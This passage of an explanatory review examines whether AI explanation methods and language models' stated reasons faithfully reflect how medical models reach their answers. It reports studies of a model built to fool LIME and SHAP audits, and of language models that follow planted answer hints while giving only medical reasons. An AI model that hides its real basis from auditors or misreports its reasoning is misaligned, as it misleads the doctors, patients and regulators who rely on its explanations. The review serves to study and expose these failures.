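That check was possible only because Kamalov had the hidden results. In a hospital, nobody knows what the missing scan would show, but software could try a range of plausible results and report how much the predicted risk would change.

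### Do heatmaps depend on the model at all?

In an image, every pixel is an input. The simplest heatmaps use the gradient, which is how much the output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. Integrated gradients adds up these gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Grad-CAM uses one of the network's later layers to score larger areas, and tends to produce smooth blobs. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the output falls.

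Heatmaps are hard to judge by eye. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues showed this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) with two randomisation tests. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, until nothing it had learned was left. A heatmap that explains what a network has learned should change drastically when this is done. In the second, they trained a new network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network could do no better than guess on new images, so its heatmaps should look quite different from those of a network trained on the true labels.

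Gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that had been popular for its crisp pictures, failed, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. The heatmaps from these two methods barely changed, however much of the network the researchers destroyed. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using the model at all. On a photograph of a bird, such a heatmap outlines the bird, which is also the part of the image a person would expect a bird-recognising network to use.

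A researcher could run the same test on CT scans by retraining a network on randomly assigned diagnoses. If the new heatmaps matched the original ones, the originals could not have explained anything about how the scans relate to the diagnoses. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, notes that some methods that fail these tests had performed very well on other measures.

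The results for integrated gradients depended on how the researchers compared the heatmaps. The bird's shape remained visible after they had randomised many layers, and measures of visual similarity stayed high. But the randomisation almost immediately scrambled the signs of the scores, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the answer. The shape remained because this method multiplies the gradient by the image, so the heatmap always contains some of the image.

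A randomisation test can rule out a bad method, but passing the test doesn't establish that a method is faithful to the model. A heatmap may change completely when the network changes and still highlight a part of a particular X-ray that the network didn't use.

### What can go wrong with an ablation test?

An ablation test, or deletion test, comes closer to checking a particular explanation. The tester replaces an input and measures how much the output changes. For the sepsis alert, replacing the lactate with an average value might lower the risk from 0.71 to 0.45, while replacing the temperature might lower it only to 0.69. In a fuller version, the tester removes inputs one by one, starting with the highest-scoring. If the explanation is faithful, the output should fall faster than when the tester removes inputs at random.

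The first difficulty is that removing part of an input can create one unlike any the model saw in training, such as a chest X-ray with a black square over the heart. If the output changes, the model may have relied on the heart, or the unfamiliar square may have made its output erratic. As a precaution, the tester can cover an area of the same size elsewhere and compare the results.

Another difficulty is duplicated information. Lactate and blood acidity often worsen together. If the sepsis model receives both, removing either one may barely change the score, and the tester could wrongly conclude that the model uses neither. Removing both together would reveal the mistake, but a model with many inputs has too many combinations to test.

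A test called "remove and retrain" deals with unfamiliar inputs by removing the supposedly important features from the data and training a new model on what remains. If the new model is much less accurate, those features contained useful information. But it is a different model, and it may have learned to use blood acidity where the original used lactate. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) also raise a practical objection in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. The people who need explanations often have no access to the underlying model. For example, a hospital that buys a sealed product can't retrain it.

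Some tests also favour explanations that use the same method as the test. An occlusion heatmap records how the output changes when someone covers each patch of an image in grey, so it will do well in an ablation test that covers patches in the same grey. A high score on that test is weak evidence of how the model treats ordinary images.

### Does agreement with radiologists make a heatmap faithful?

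Many medical studies compare heatmaps with regions that experts have marked. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2021), Saporta, Gui and colleagues had two radiologists outline ten kinds of finding, such as fluid around the lung. A separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings to set a realistic human standard. The researchers tested seven heatmap methods.

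Grad-CAM generally did best, but its overlap with the first outlines was still, on average, about a quarter lower than the second group's (26.6% in the preprint and 24.0% in the article published in 2022). On an easier test, which checked only whether the hottest point of the heatmap fell inside the outline, the gap was 29.4%. The heatmaps did worst on small findings and those with complicated shapes. For lung lesions, the overlap was 76% lower than the second group's. For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung, Grad-CAM did better than the second group.

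These figures measure plausibility. Support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, are the most revealing case. The model detected them very well, scoring 0.969 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, but the heatmap's average overlap with the devices was only 0.163 out of 1. The model may have used the devices and the heatmap failed to show it. Or the model may have learned that patients with tubes tend to lie in a certain position, and the heatmap correctly highlighted the other parts of the image it used. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether the model or the heatmap caused the low overlap.

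A newer experiment first establishes which region the model needs. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, tested models that answer written questions about images. They asked whether an X-ray showed a particular finding and kept a case only if it passed three checks:

1. The model answered correctly.
2. When an image editor removed the finding from the region that experts had marked, the model changed its answer.
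3. When the editor altered the rest of the image instead, the answer stayed the same.

In these cases, agreement with the experts' region is also evidence of faithfulness, because the region was shown to affect the answer. The editor fills the region with realistic tissue, which avoids most of the problems caused by black squares. Across six models, 3,940 cases passed, about half with direct answers and half with step-by-step reasoning.

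The researchers then tested 11 existing methods and one of their own, MedFocus. The table gives the average overlap for direct answers in three collections of X-rays. Overlap is the area that the heatmap's box and the experts' box share, as a percentage of the total area the two boxes cover together.

| Method | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 12% | 9% | 13% |
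| Occlusion | 22% | 14% | 21% |
| Grad-CAM | 34% | 9% | 20% |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39% | 8% | 23% |
| MedFocus | 54% | 15% | 33% |

Even the 39% overstates performance, because gradient-weighted attention marked such large areas that it covered nearly all of the correct region almost every time, along with much else. Grad-CAM, which had passed the sanity checks of 2018, did poorly in these newer models. Adjusting how high a pixel had to score to be counted roughly doubled the average overlap for integrated gradients, from 13% to 26%, but MedFocus averaged 38%.

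MedFocus first divides the X-ray into named parts, such as the left lung and the outline of the heart. It blacks out each part in turn, along with some combinations, and reports the one whose removal most reduces the probability of the model's original answer. It gives both a box and a name, such as "cardiac silhouette". Blacking out a part worked better than replacing it with realistic tissue, even though it risks giving the model unfamiliar inputs. Blacking out areas of the same size elsewhere had much less effect, so the drop in probability was not just a reaction to the blacking out itself.

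The benchmark has two limits. A model might need only one corner of the marked region, and a heatmap that correctly highlighted that corner would get a low score. More seriously, only 2.3% of questions passed all three checks for one general-purpose model, and 4.9% for a version of it with further medical training. The benchmark can't score heatmaps for the remaining questions, which are the cases where a doctor most needs a faithful heatmap. They include questions the model answered wrongly and questions it answered correctly without depending on the marked region in the way the checks required.

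All six were also fairly small open models, because several of the methods need access to a model's internals. A hospital that uses a commercial model through the supplier's servers normally doesn't have that access, so it couldn't produce many of these heatmaps.

### Can a model hide what it uses?

Nobody designed the models discussed so far to mislead. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) considers a company that wants to use a discriminatory model and knows that a regulator will inspect the model with these tools.

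LIME and SHAP learn about a model mainly from artificial inputs, which often look different from real people's data. A model can therefore be built to discriminate against real people but use harmless features when an input looks artificial. Slack and colleagues built such models with data on criminal defendants, crime rates in different communities, and loan applicants. On real cases, the models were designed to decide only by race or, for loans, by gender. With the strongest version of the deception, LIME ranked a harmless feature first for every test case in two of the datasets and for 91% in the third. The deception worked less completely on SHAP, but SHAP still failed to rank race or gender first in most cases.

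This demonstration does not show that any hospital supplier has done this. *SHLIME* (2025) is one attempt at a defence. The finding still affects how an auditor should work. If an exam board suspected its essay marker of penalising students from certain schools, a clean SHAP chart from the supplier would be weak evidence that it did not. The board could learn more by comparing marks for real essays of similar quality from different schools, or by changing only the school's name on a real script, because these essays are much closer to the inputs the model receives in ordinary use.

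### What if two methods disagree?

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who regularly used explanation methods. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results conflicted. They worried when two methods gave different top features, ranked those features differently, or gave opposite results on whether a feature raised or lowered the output. They did not mind differences in the numbers alone, because the methods use different scales.

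The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets of defendants, borrowers, news articles and photographs. Their measures included the share of top features that two methods had in common and the share that both ranked in the same position. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.90 between their rankings of image regions. But two gradient methods, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, had almost no correlation (0.001) across individual pixels. Disagreement tended to increase with the number of features and the complexity of the model.

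In a follow-up study, the researchers asked academics and data scientists which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. None of the datasets was medical, but hospital data scientists use the same tools.

Two methods can disagree and both be right, as the two Shapley calculations did for lactate. So when a supplier has chosen one method from several and shows only that result, it is misleading to call it "the explanation" of a score.

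Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024) that, for reasonably flexible models such as neural networks, some attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at some common tasks, including predicting how the output would respond to a small change in an input. The result applies to methods whose scores have two desirable properties, completeness and linearity. Complete scores add up to the difference from the reference. Scores are linear if the scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of the models' separate scores. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

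Suppose a model's risk estimate depends only on lactate. The reference patient has a lactate of 1.0 and a risk of 0.10, and our patient has a lactate of 3.2 and a risk of 0.40. Lactate must get a score of +0.30, because it is the only input and the scores have to add up to the difference in risk. In one model, the risk might still be rising at 3.2, so a slightly lower lactate would reduce it. In another, the risk might have peaked at 2.8 and begun to fall, so a slightly lower lactate would increase it. The score is +0.30 in both models, so the doctor can't tell from it whether a slightly lower lactate would reduce or increase the estimated risk.

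The theorem is about the worst case and does not imply that SHAP is usually useless. The output of many medical models rises or falls fairly steadily with each input, and SHAP scores are a better guide to those models. The researchers recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. For example, a doctor who wants to know how a lactate of 3.0 would affect the model's output can have the software run the model with that value.

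### Counterfactuals and explanations with guarantees

A counterfactual explanation similarly describes a small change to the input that would have changed the result, such as "the alert would not have gone out if the lactate had been below 2.4". Software finds such changes by searching for the nearest input that crosses the threshold. The EU's highest court suggested this kind of explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

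The great advantage of a counterfactual is that anyone with access to the model can check it by entering the new value. If the score falls below 0.60, the statement is true of the model. But several counterfactuals may be true at once, as with the spelling and length of the student's essay. In the simplified risk model, which raises an alarm at 0.40, the patient's risk of 0.45 would drop to 0.15 with normal lactate or to 0.30 if she were younger, and software might report only one of these.

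Counterfactuals can also describe impossible changes. The patient can't become younger, and her lactate would not normally fall while everything else stayed the same. A counterfactual about the model also isn't medical advice, because a drug that lowered lactate without treating the infection might switch off the alarm and leave the patient just as ill.

An abductive explanation gives a smallest set of facts that guarantees the result, whatever the values of all the other inputs. On the hospital's scoring card, for example, a call to the doctor requires three points. Low blood pressure gives two, and fast breathing and fever give one each. If a patient has low pressure and fast breathing but no fever, those two facts guarantee the call whatever her temperature. If she also has a fever, there are two explanations: low pressure with fast breathing, and low pressure with fever. Low pressure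 appears in both because no patient can reach three points without it.

LIME and SHAP can't offer this guarantee. *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning* (Sonna and Grastien, 2026) uses it to audit diagnostic models against critical symptoms, each of which is enough on its own for a doctor to make a diagnosis. The audit first looks for patients with a critical symptom whom the model wrongly declares healthy. For the remaining patients with that symptom, it searches for an abductive explanation that leaves the symptom out. If one exists, the model would have reached the same diagnosis without the symptom, and the audit counts the case as misaligned with clinical reasoning. The paper applies the method to data on breast cancer, heart disease and mental health.

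The second check seems too strict. A patient may have a critical symptom and also plenty of other evidence for the same disease. It is reasonable for a model to diagnose her from either, but a model that would do so fails the audit. The audit's results are still useful because an abductive explanation is faithful by construction, and a doctor can see exactly which other facts would have been enough for the diagnosis and decide whether they make sense.

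To establish this guarantee, software must prove that no combination of the remaining inputs could change the result. This is manageable for a card with three lines but extremely demanding for a large neural network that reads images. Some of those combinations may also describe impossible patients, in which case the explanation includes more facts than any real case requires. Knowing which values can occur together can reduce this problem, but someone has to supply that knowledge or extract it reliably from the data.

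### How did explanations expose models that took shortcuts?

Imperfect explanations can still reveal serious faults. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many groups reported that models could detect the disease accurately from chest X-rays. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020; final version 2021) investigated what such models had learned.

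The researchers suspected the training data. Developers had often taken X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and X-rays of other patients from another, so a model could do very well by recognising the source without learning anything about the disease. The researchers built a typical model and slight variations of it. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, they eventually audited hundreds of models with thousands of X-rays. The models performed worse on images from new sources, as one would expect if they had learned a shortcut.

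The drop showed that something was wrong, and heatmaps gave a clue to the cause. They often highlighted areas outside the lungs, including the letters and symbols that radiographers place on an image to mark the patient's left or right side. The researchers also used a second kind of network to redraw X-rays so that the model would classify negative images as positive. These redrawn images are a visual form of counterfactual explanation, and some had altered markers. Finally, the researchers edited the suspicious features directly, for example by swapping markers between X-rays, and found that this affected the models' predictions.

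The editing made the case convincing because if changing the marker changes the prediction, the model must be using the marker. A heatmap that highlights the marker is weaker evidence because it might be wrong, as the sanity checks had shown two years earlier. A developer who saw some red over the lungs in a few heatmaps and checked no further could easily have missed the fault.

A heatmap centred on the lungs would also have been poor evidence that a model was sound, because it shows where the model responded but not what it responded to. If one hospital's scanner produces slightly darker images than another's, a model could learn to recognise the difference from the lungs as well as from any other part of the image. To check for this, a tester would have to change the brightness of the image without changing anything else about the lungs.

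## Do a language model's stated reasons match how it reached its answer?

The numbers and heatmaps in the last section come from separate software, but a language model can also explain its own answer in ordinary English, which a doctor or student will find much easier to read. Researchers have repeatedly shown that these explanations can leave out whatever actually changed the answer. They have also found that models often cite medical findings that can be removed without changing the answer. This second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because faithful explanations could produce it too.

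### Why might the reasons differ from the computation?

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it passes all the text so far through a network whose layers compute long lists of numbers called activations. The network then outputs a probability for every possible next token. The model generates its stated reasons in the same way as its answer. As with the essay marker's comments, training does not normally include checking these reasons against the computation that produced the answer.

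If a doctor asks a model which antibiotic to give and then asks why, the model can write a good explanation from the case and from what textbooks say about antibiotics, whether or not those considerations led to its answer. A model can also write out its reasoning before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought. This reasoning is more likely to reflect how the model reached its answer, because the written steps become part of the input for everything that follows. But the original question is still in the input too, so the model may answer directly from it without using the steps.

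*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), a study of individual reasoning steps, cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to solve the problem, but that in other cases a model keeps writing steps long after it has settled on an answer. The latter may often happen with medical exam questions, since many models do just as well on them without any written reasoning.

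### What happens when the prompt contains a hint?

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues added hints to questions, such as an answer suggested by the user. The hints changed many answers, but the models' explanations gave other reasons for the new answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues ran similar tests on models trained to reason at length. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, both teams found that models frequently based an answer on a hint without mentioning it.

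Hint tests are persuasive because the researcher knows what changed the answer. If a model answers A without the hint and B with it, the hint caused the change, and an explanation that doesn't mention the hint omits the main cause.

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) applied this test to medicine in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*. They gave three commercial models 100 questions from MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" to each question and asked for two to four sentences of reasoning.

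| Model | Right without a hint | Right with a wrong hint | Followed the wrong hint | Mentioned the wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

Following such a hint may be reasonable, since a line that gives the correct answer looks like an answer key. The problem is failing to mention it. A doctor who read ChatGPT's explanation of a wrong answer would have seen only medical reasons for it. Mentioning the hint did not make Claude less likely to follow it when it was wrong, which Claude did about 80% of the time either way.

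A referral letter that names a suspected diagnosis could influence a model's answer much as a hint in a prompt does. If the model repeats that diagnosis but cites only the patient's symptoms as its reasons, the doctor may mistake the answer for an independent second opinion.

How often the models mentioned the hint is less certain than how often they followed it. Afolabi and colleagues used software that searched for phrases containing the word "hint", so it would have missed wording such as "since the answer is given as B". They checked a sample by hand but describe their figures as lower bounds. ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro may also have mentioned the hint in the long reasoning they normally write before replying, which users don't see in full.

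*CRoS* (2026) uses a cleaner version of the test. It keeps only questions that the model answers correctly without help, then hints at a wrong answer. The questions are open-ended, so the model is unlikely to arrive at the hinted answer by chance. Another model judges whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence. Only cases where the answer switched count towards the score. This matters because a hint that changes nothing may not belong in the explanation. For instance, when the hint was right, none of Claude's explanations mentioned it, but Claude would have got 89 of those 100 questions right without it.

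Afolabi and colleagues also showed the models three worked examples in which the right answer was always option B. The pattern had little effect on later answers, although Turpin and colleagues had found that such patterns influenced older models.

### Do the findings a model cites affect its answer?

An ablation test starts from the model's explanation instead of a planted cue. For their version, Afolabi and colleagues required a model to support each step of its reasoning with an exact quotation from the question. They then blanked out one quotation at a time, asked the question again, and counted how often the answer changed.

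| Model | Removals that changed the answer | When first right, removals that made it wrong | When first wrong, removals that made it right | Questions first answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 10% | 5% | 31% | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 12% | 11% | 14% | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11% | 9% | 22% | 11 |

When Afolabi and colleagues removed the cited steps one at a time, roughly nine in ten made no difference. Removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoiled right ones, which the researchers took as likely evidence of unfaithful reasoning, though not proof. That comparison rests on between 8 and 14 wrong answers per model, and the difference was clearly larger than chance might produce only for ChatGPT.

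In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran a larger test of this kind, with six models and 150 MedQA questions. Each model answered a question and listed five clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers then removed each concept from the question in turn and asked again. Only 23.3% of the removals changed the answer, which is, on average, fewer than 1.2 of the five concepts.

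Bolla and colleagues also reported what they call a correctness paradox. The share of cited concepts that mattered averaged 0.212 when the answer was right and 0.398 when it was wrong. For MiniMax M2.5, the figures were 0.09 and 0.41. Answers that stayed the same over repeated runs also scored lower than answers that varied. They suggest that models may reach right answers through shortcuts, such as "elderly patient with sudden confusion means delirium", and then add plausible clinical reasons.

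Two models could also give the same answer for apparently different reasons. Across all pairs of models, answers agreed 81% of the time, but the lists of concepts overlapped by only 8.8%. Some of this gap may come from wording, because one model may list "cardiac anomalies" where another lists "overriding great vessel". Even the same model's lists overlapped very little from one run to the next.

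### Could faithful explanations give the same results?

One question that Afolabi and colleagues used describes a baby boy with repeated bacterial infections, light skin and silver hair. Under the microscope, some of his white blood cells contain large bubbles with microbes inside. The answer is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disease. The first ablation removed the phrase "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still said that he had been in hospital several times "due to his bacterial infections", so the model still had almost all the information.

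Removing a finding completely can still leave another that substitutes for it, as with lactate and blood acidity in the sepsis model. If the silver hair and the unusual blood cells are each enough for the diagnosis, a model that uses both will give the same answer when the test removes either one, so the test will wrongly count both as unused.

A good exam question usually contains several findings that point to the right answer. That alone could explain why so few removals mattered, but not why wrong answers scored higher. Explaining the higher scores also requires the fact that a model's wrong answers tend to be less stable.

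A hypothetical model cites five findings for every answer and uses all five. On the questions it gets right, four of the findings have a substitute elsewhere in the case, so only removing the fifth changes its answer. The model therefore scores 1/5, or 0.20.

On the questions the model gets wrong, all five findings have substitutes, but its answers vary. Even if nobody edits the question, it gives the recorded answer 60% of the time and a different one 40% of the time. Removing any one finding will therefore seem to change the answer 40% of the time, so the score is 0.40. The example's two scores are almost the same as the study's 0.212 and 0.398, although no explanation in the example is a rationalisation.

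*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) makes a related objection to faithfulness tests in general, arguing that a single run should not count as definitive evidence because answers and explanations vary between runs.

Bolla and colleagues do not describe a control in which they repeated the ablation procedure without removing anything. But they asked each question ten times and, separately, reworded it in three ways meant to preserve its meaning, so their figures allow a rough comparison.

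| Model | Repeated runs that departed from the usual answer | Rewordings that changed the answer | Removals of a cited concept that changed the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 8% | 16% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 17% | 30% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 8% | 14% | 33% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 9% | 14% | 13% |
| MedGemma 27B | 4% | 10% | 23% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 27% | 51% | 28% |

For GLM, MiniMax and OpenBioLLM, harmless rewording changed the answer at least as often as removing a concept the model had cited, so their scores could be mostly noise. For DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma, removing a cited concept had more than twice the effect of rewording, which suggests at least some of those concepts affected the answer. The comparison is imperfect because rewording alters the whole question, while a removal alters only a few words.

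In the study's worked example, GPT-4o mini chose option A for a newborn with a heart defect, and the test classed three of five concepts as causes of that answer. Two of the three, "DiGeorge syndrome" and "hypoparathyroidism", do not appear in the case as the paper prints it. When the researchers merely reworded the question, the model switched from A to C in one of three attempts.

A better experiment would need several controls:

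- Ask the unedited question many times and subtract the rate at which the answer changes anyway. If that rate is 38% and removals give 40%, the removals account for only two points.
- Remove uncited details of similar length. If they matter as much as the cited ones, the citations say little about what the model used.
- Remove the cited findings in pairs and all together, to expose substitutes.
- Replace a finding with one that points to a different diagnosis, because a replacement is harder to ignore than a gap.
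- Have clinicians judge whether the edited case still supports the original answer.
- Compare right and wrong answers only where the model's answers are equally stable.

If right answers still scored lower after all this, the case for rationalisation would be much stronger.

### What have more careful tests found?

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) dealt with the instability by sampling 50 responses to each version of a question. They also had a language model rewrite each changed question so that it read naturally, instead of leaving a blank.

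In their opening example, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two candidates for a nursing job. It chose a 26-year-old woman over a 54-year-old man 74% of the time, and its explanations cited skills, traits and age. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, and none of its explanations in either case mentioned gender.

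For each concept in a question, Matton and colleagues measured two quantities. The first is the concept's effect on the answers:

effect = Σ p′(y) log [p′(y) / p(y)]

Here p(y) is the probability of answer y to the original question, p′(y) is its probability after the change, and the sum is over all answer options. If the answers go from a 90–10 split to a 60–40 split, the effect is 0.6 × log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31 with natural logarithms. If the split doesn't change, the effect is zero. The second quantity is how often the explanations present the concept as a reason. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two, so a score of 1 means that the explanations cite concepts with larger effects correspondingly more often.

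On 30 MedQA questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. The uncertainty was large, with a range of 0.01 to 0.59 for Claude.

One question asks for the best long-term treatment for a 19-year-old who collapsed at cheerleading practice, insists that she is fat, and refuses food and fluids. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer (0.32), but Claude never mentioned it in its explanations. It nearly always mentioned her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had effects of 0.07 and 0.10. A doctor who read those explanations would have misjudged which details influenced the answer.

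This method still changes one concept at a time, so it can miss a finding that the model used if other findings can substitute for it. Matton and colleagues also acknowledge that it sometimes fails when concepts are correlated. But redundancy can't explain why the patient's mental state had a large effect even though the explanations left it out, because substitutes can't create a large effect.

*Towards Transparent Reasoning* (McMillan, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) used the same measure to find out which choices raise faithfulness, comparing several ways of prompting three models. The table gives the scores on medical questions.

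| Prompt | GPT-4.1 mini | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worked examples | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Ten worked examples | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Answer first, then explain | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| Write an explanation, then answer from it | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Hide key details and reveal those the model requests | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.25 |

They concluded that prompts have a substantial effect, but that no setting is best for every model. They also found that after instruction tuning, which is further training that makes a model follow requests, the larger Llama model's score rose from 0.08 to 0.22 and the smaller one's from 0.02 to 0.29.

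These results are suggestive at best. Each score comes from only 20 questions, and the uncertainty range includes zero for 13 of the 15 figures in the table and for all four in the tuning comparison. McMillan and colleagues also point out that the tuned models may simply follow the test's instructions better.

They also note that the measure is flawed because correlation ignores the overall size of the numbers. Suppose three concepts have effects of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, and the explanations mention them 80%, 90% and 100% of the time. The correlation is a perfect 1, even though the explanations present three nearly irrelevant concepts as important.

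A researcher can also alter the model's written reasoning instead of removing evidence. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) cut reasoning short, deleted steps or changed decisive words, then had the model continue from the altered text. They tested 14 models on four sets of medical questions. The changes moved accuracy by no more than 1.6 percentage points in 11 of the models. In nine open models, asking for step-by-step reasoning generally did not improve accuracy over asking for the answer alone.

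The models still had the question, so they could solve it again. Similarly, a student who loses the page with her working may still give the right answer, even if the page described her thinking accurately. Xu and colleagues distinguish such "decorative" reasoning, which does not drive the answer, from unfaithful reasoning, which misdescribes whatever did.

Researchers changed clinical details in medical questions given to language models. One question asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. After they changed "acute" to "chronic", Llama 3.1 8B still wrote about acute mountain sickness and chose the same drug. Across the 11 models whose reasoning they could examine, 72.9% of such edits neither appeared in the reasoning nor changed the answer.

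Two clinicians then reviewed 197 edited questions and never agreed that an edit had clearly changed the right answer. The models were therefore usually right to keep their answers, which supports the redundancy objection. The reasoning about mountain sickness was still flawed, because it described a different question from the one the model was given. In other cases, the model may have considered the new detail without mentioning it.

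Both clinicians judged that 10 of 75 answers changed by the edits were harmful. In one, changing the patient's demographic details led a model to treat a case that resembled sepsis as non-urgent.

Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, describe faithfulness as the weakest area in evaluating clinical reasoning. They found only one clinical study that tested it with ablation. Newer work by Bolla, Xu and their colleagues has helped, but it also relies on exam questions. These experiments do not show how faithful a model's reasons are when it summarises a hospital record, which may cover years and contain later entries that overrule earlier ones.

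### Can readers judge the explanations themselves?

Afolabi and colleagues also had the three models answer 30 questions that members of the public had posted on a medical forum. Five doctors and ten lay people rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written each one.

| Average rating | ChatGPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
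| Doctors: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Doctors: potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Lay people: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Lay people: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

The doctors saw clear differences in quality, while the lay people trusted all three models about equally. Lay people tended to trust Gemini's answers more when doctors considered them more accurate, but ChatGPT and Claude showed almost no such relationship. Lay people also found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when doctors rated them more accurate and complete.

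The study was small, and its raters agreed only moderately. Half of the lay people were studying for a bachelor's degree, and their average age was about 25, so they may not represent patients in general. The researchers also capped the length of Claude's answers, which may have lowered its score for completeness.

These ratings measure whether an explanation is plausible, not whether it reflects how the model reached its answer. ChatGPT received the doctors' highest ratings for accuracy, although in the earlier test its explanations never mentioned the hints that had changed most of its answers.

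A better task for readers is to predict how the model will answer a similar case. If a model's stated reason for recommending antibiotics is a fever, a reader should expect a different recommendation for a similar patient without one. Explanations that help people or software make such predictions correctly contain information about the model's behaviour.

Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, tested whether a model's explanations help readers predict its answers to related questions, using news summaries and medical advice. In one illustration, an explanation of advice about long-lasting nasal symptoms leads the reader to expect the model to suggest an endoscopy or scan, a bacterial culture, and a saline nasal wash. For a new patient with the same symptoms, the model's advice includes only the nasal wash, so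 one of the three predictions is right and the score is 0.33.

When people checked GPT-4 Turbo's explanations, the scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.89 for news and from 0.51 to 0.59 for medical advice. An automated test of three other models showed a similar pattern. Part of the gap may come from the method, because the software that split medical explanations into separate points did so correctly only 57% of the time. Good medical advice may also change for sound reasons when a patient adds a new detail.

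*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports more encouraging results: every model's explanations helped other models predict its behaviour, raising their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The best models' explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. A predictor that got 70 out of 100 cases right without explanations, for example, would get about 80 right with them. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a similar test in which people also make the predictions.

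A prediction test can show that explanations are generally informative, but it may miss a rare influence. An explanation that correctly cites fever and blood pressure would help predict the model's answers for most new patients, even if it omitted that the model had copied the diagnosis in the referral letter. Hint tests and prediction tests can therefore give quite different results for the same model, and one result doesn't invalidate the other.

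### Can a model say what would change its answer?

A doctor can also ask a language model for a counterfactual explanation, a change to the case that would change its answer.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) asked six models to make the smallest realistic change to a case that would make a particular alternative answer correct. MedGemma succeeded on a question about the dose of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, for a 50 kg patient. It doubled the weight to 100 kg, which correctly doubled the dose from 1,500 to 3,000 units. GPT-4o mini failed on a case of bowel disease, where it tried to alter a finding by changing the patient's sex from male to female, but its answer stayed the same.

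Only 25.3% of 900 attempts were valid, although MedGemma did much better, at 63.3%. The task may have been unfairly hard, because the target was always the first option that differed from the model's answer, and in some cases no small change may lead to that option. Language models judged whether the changes were plausible, without any check by a clinician.

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found a similar problem when models were asked how an input would have to change to alter their answer. Models often proposed changes so large that they obviously altered the answer, which told the user little. When asked for minimal changes, they often proposed changes that left the answer the same. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models did better. It also tested a prompt that steered models towards reasons people find relevant,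 which made the proposed changes smaller and more human-like, but less faithful to the model's behaviour.

In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained two models on the results of experiments that edited their prompts, and both became substantially better at predicting how such edits would change their answers. According to the paper, no such training has yet been shown to carry over to an entirely new setting. For now, it is safer to run the model on the changed case than to ask it how its answer would change.

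### Do citations or internal inspection solve the problem?

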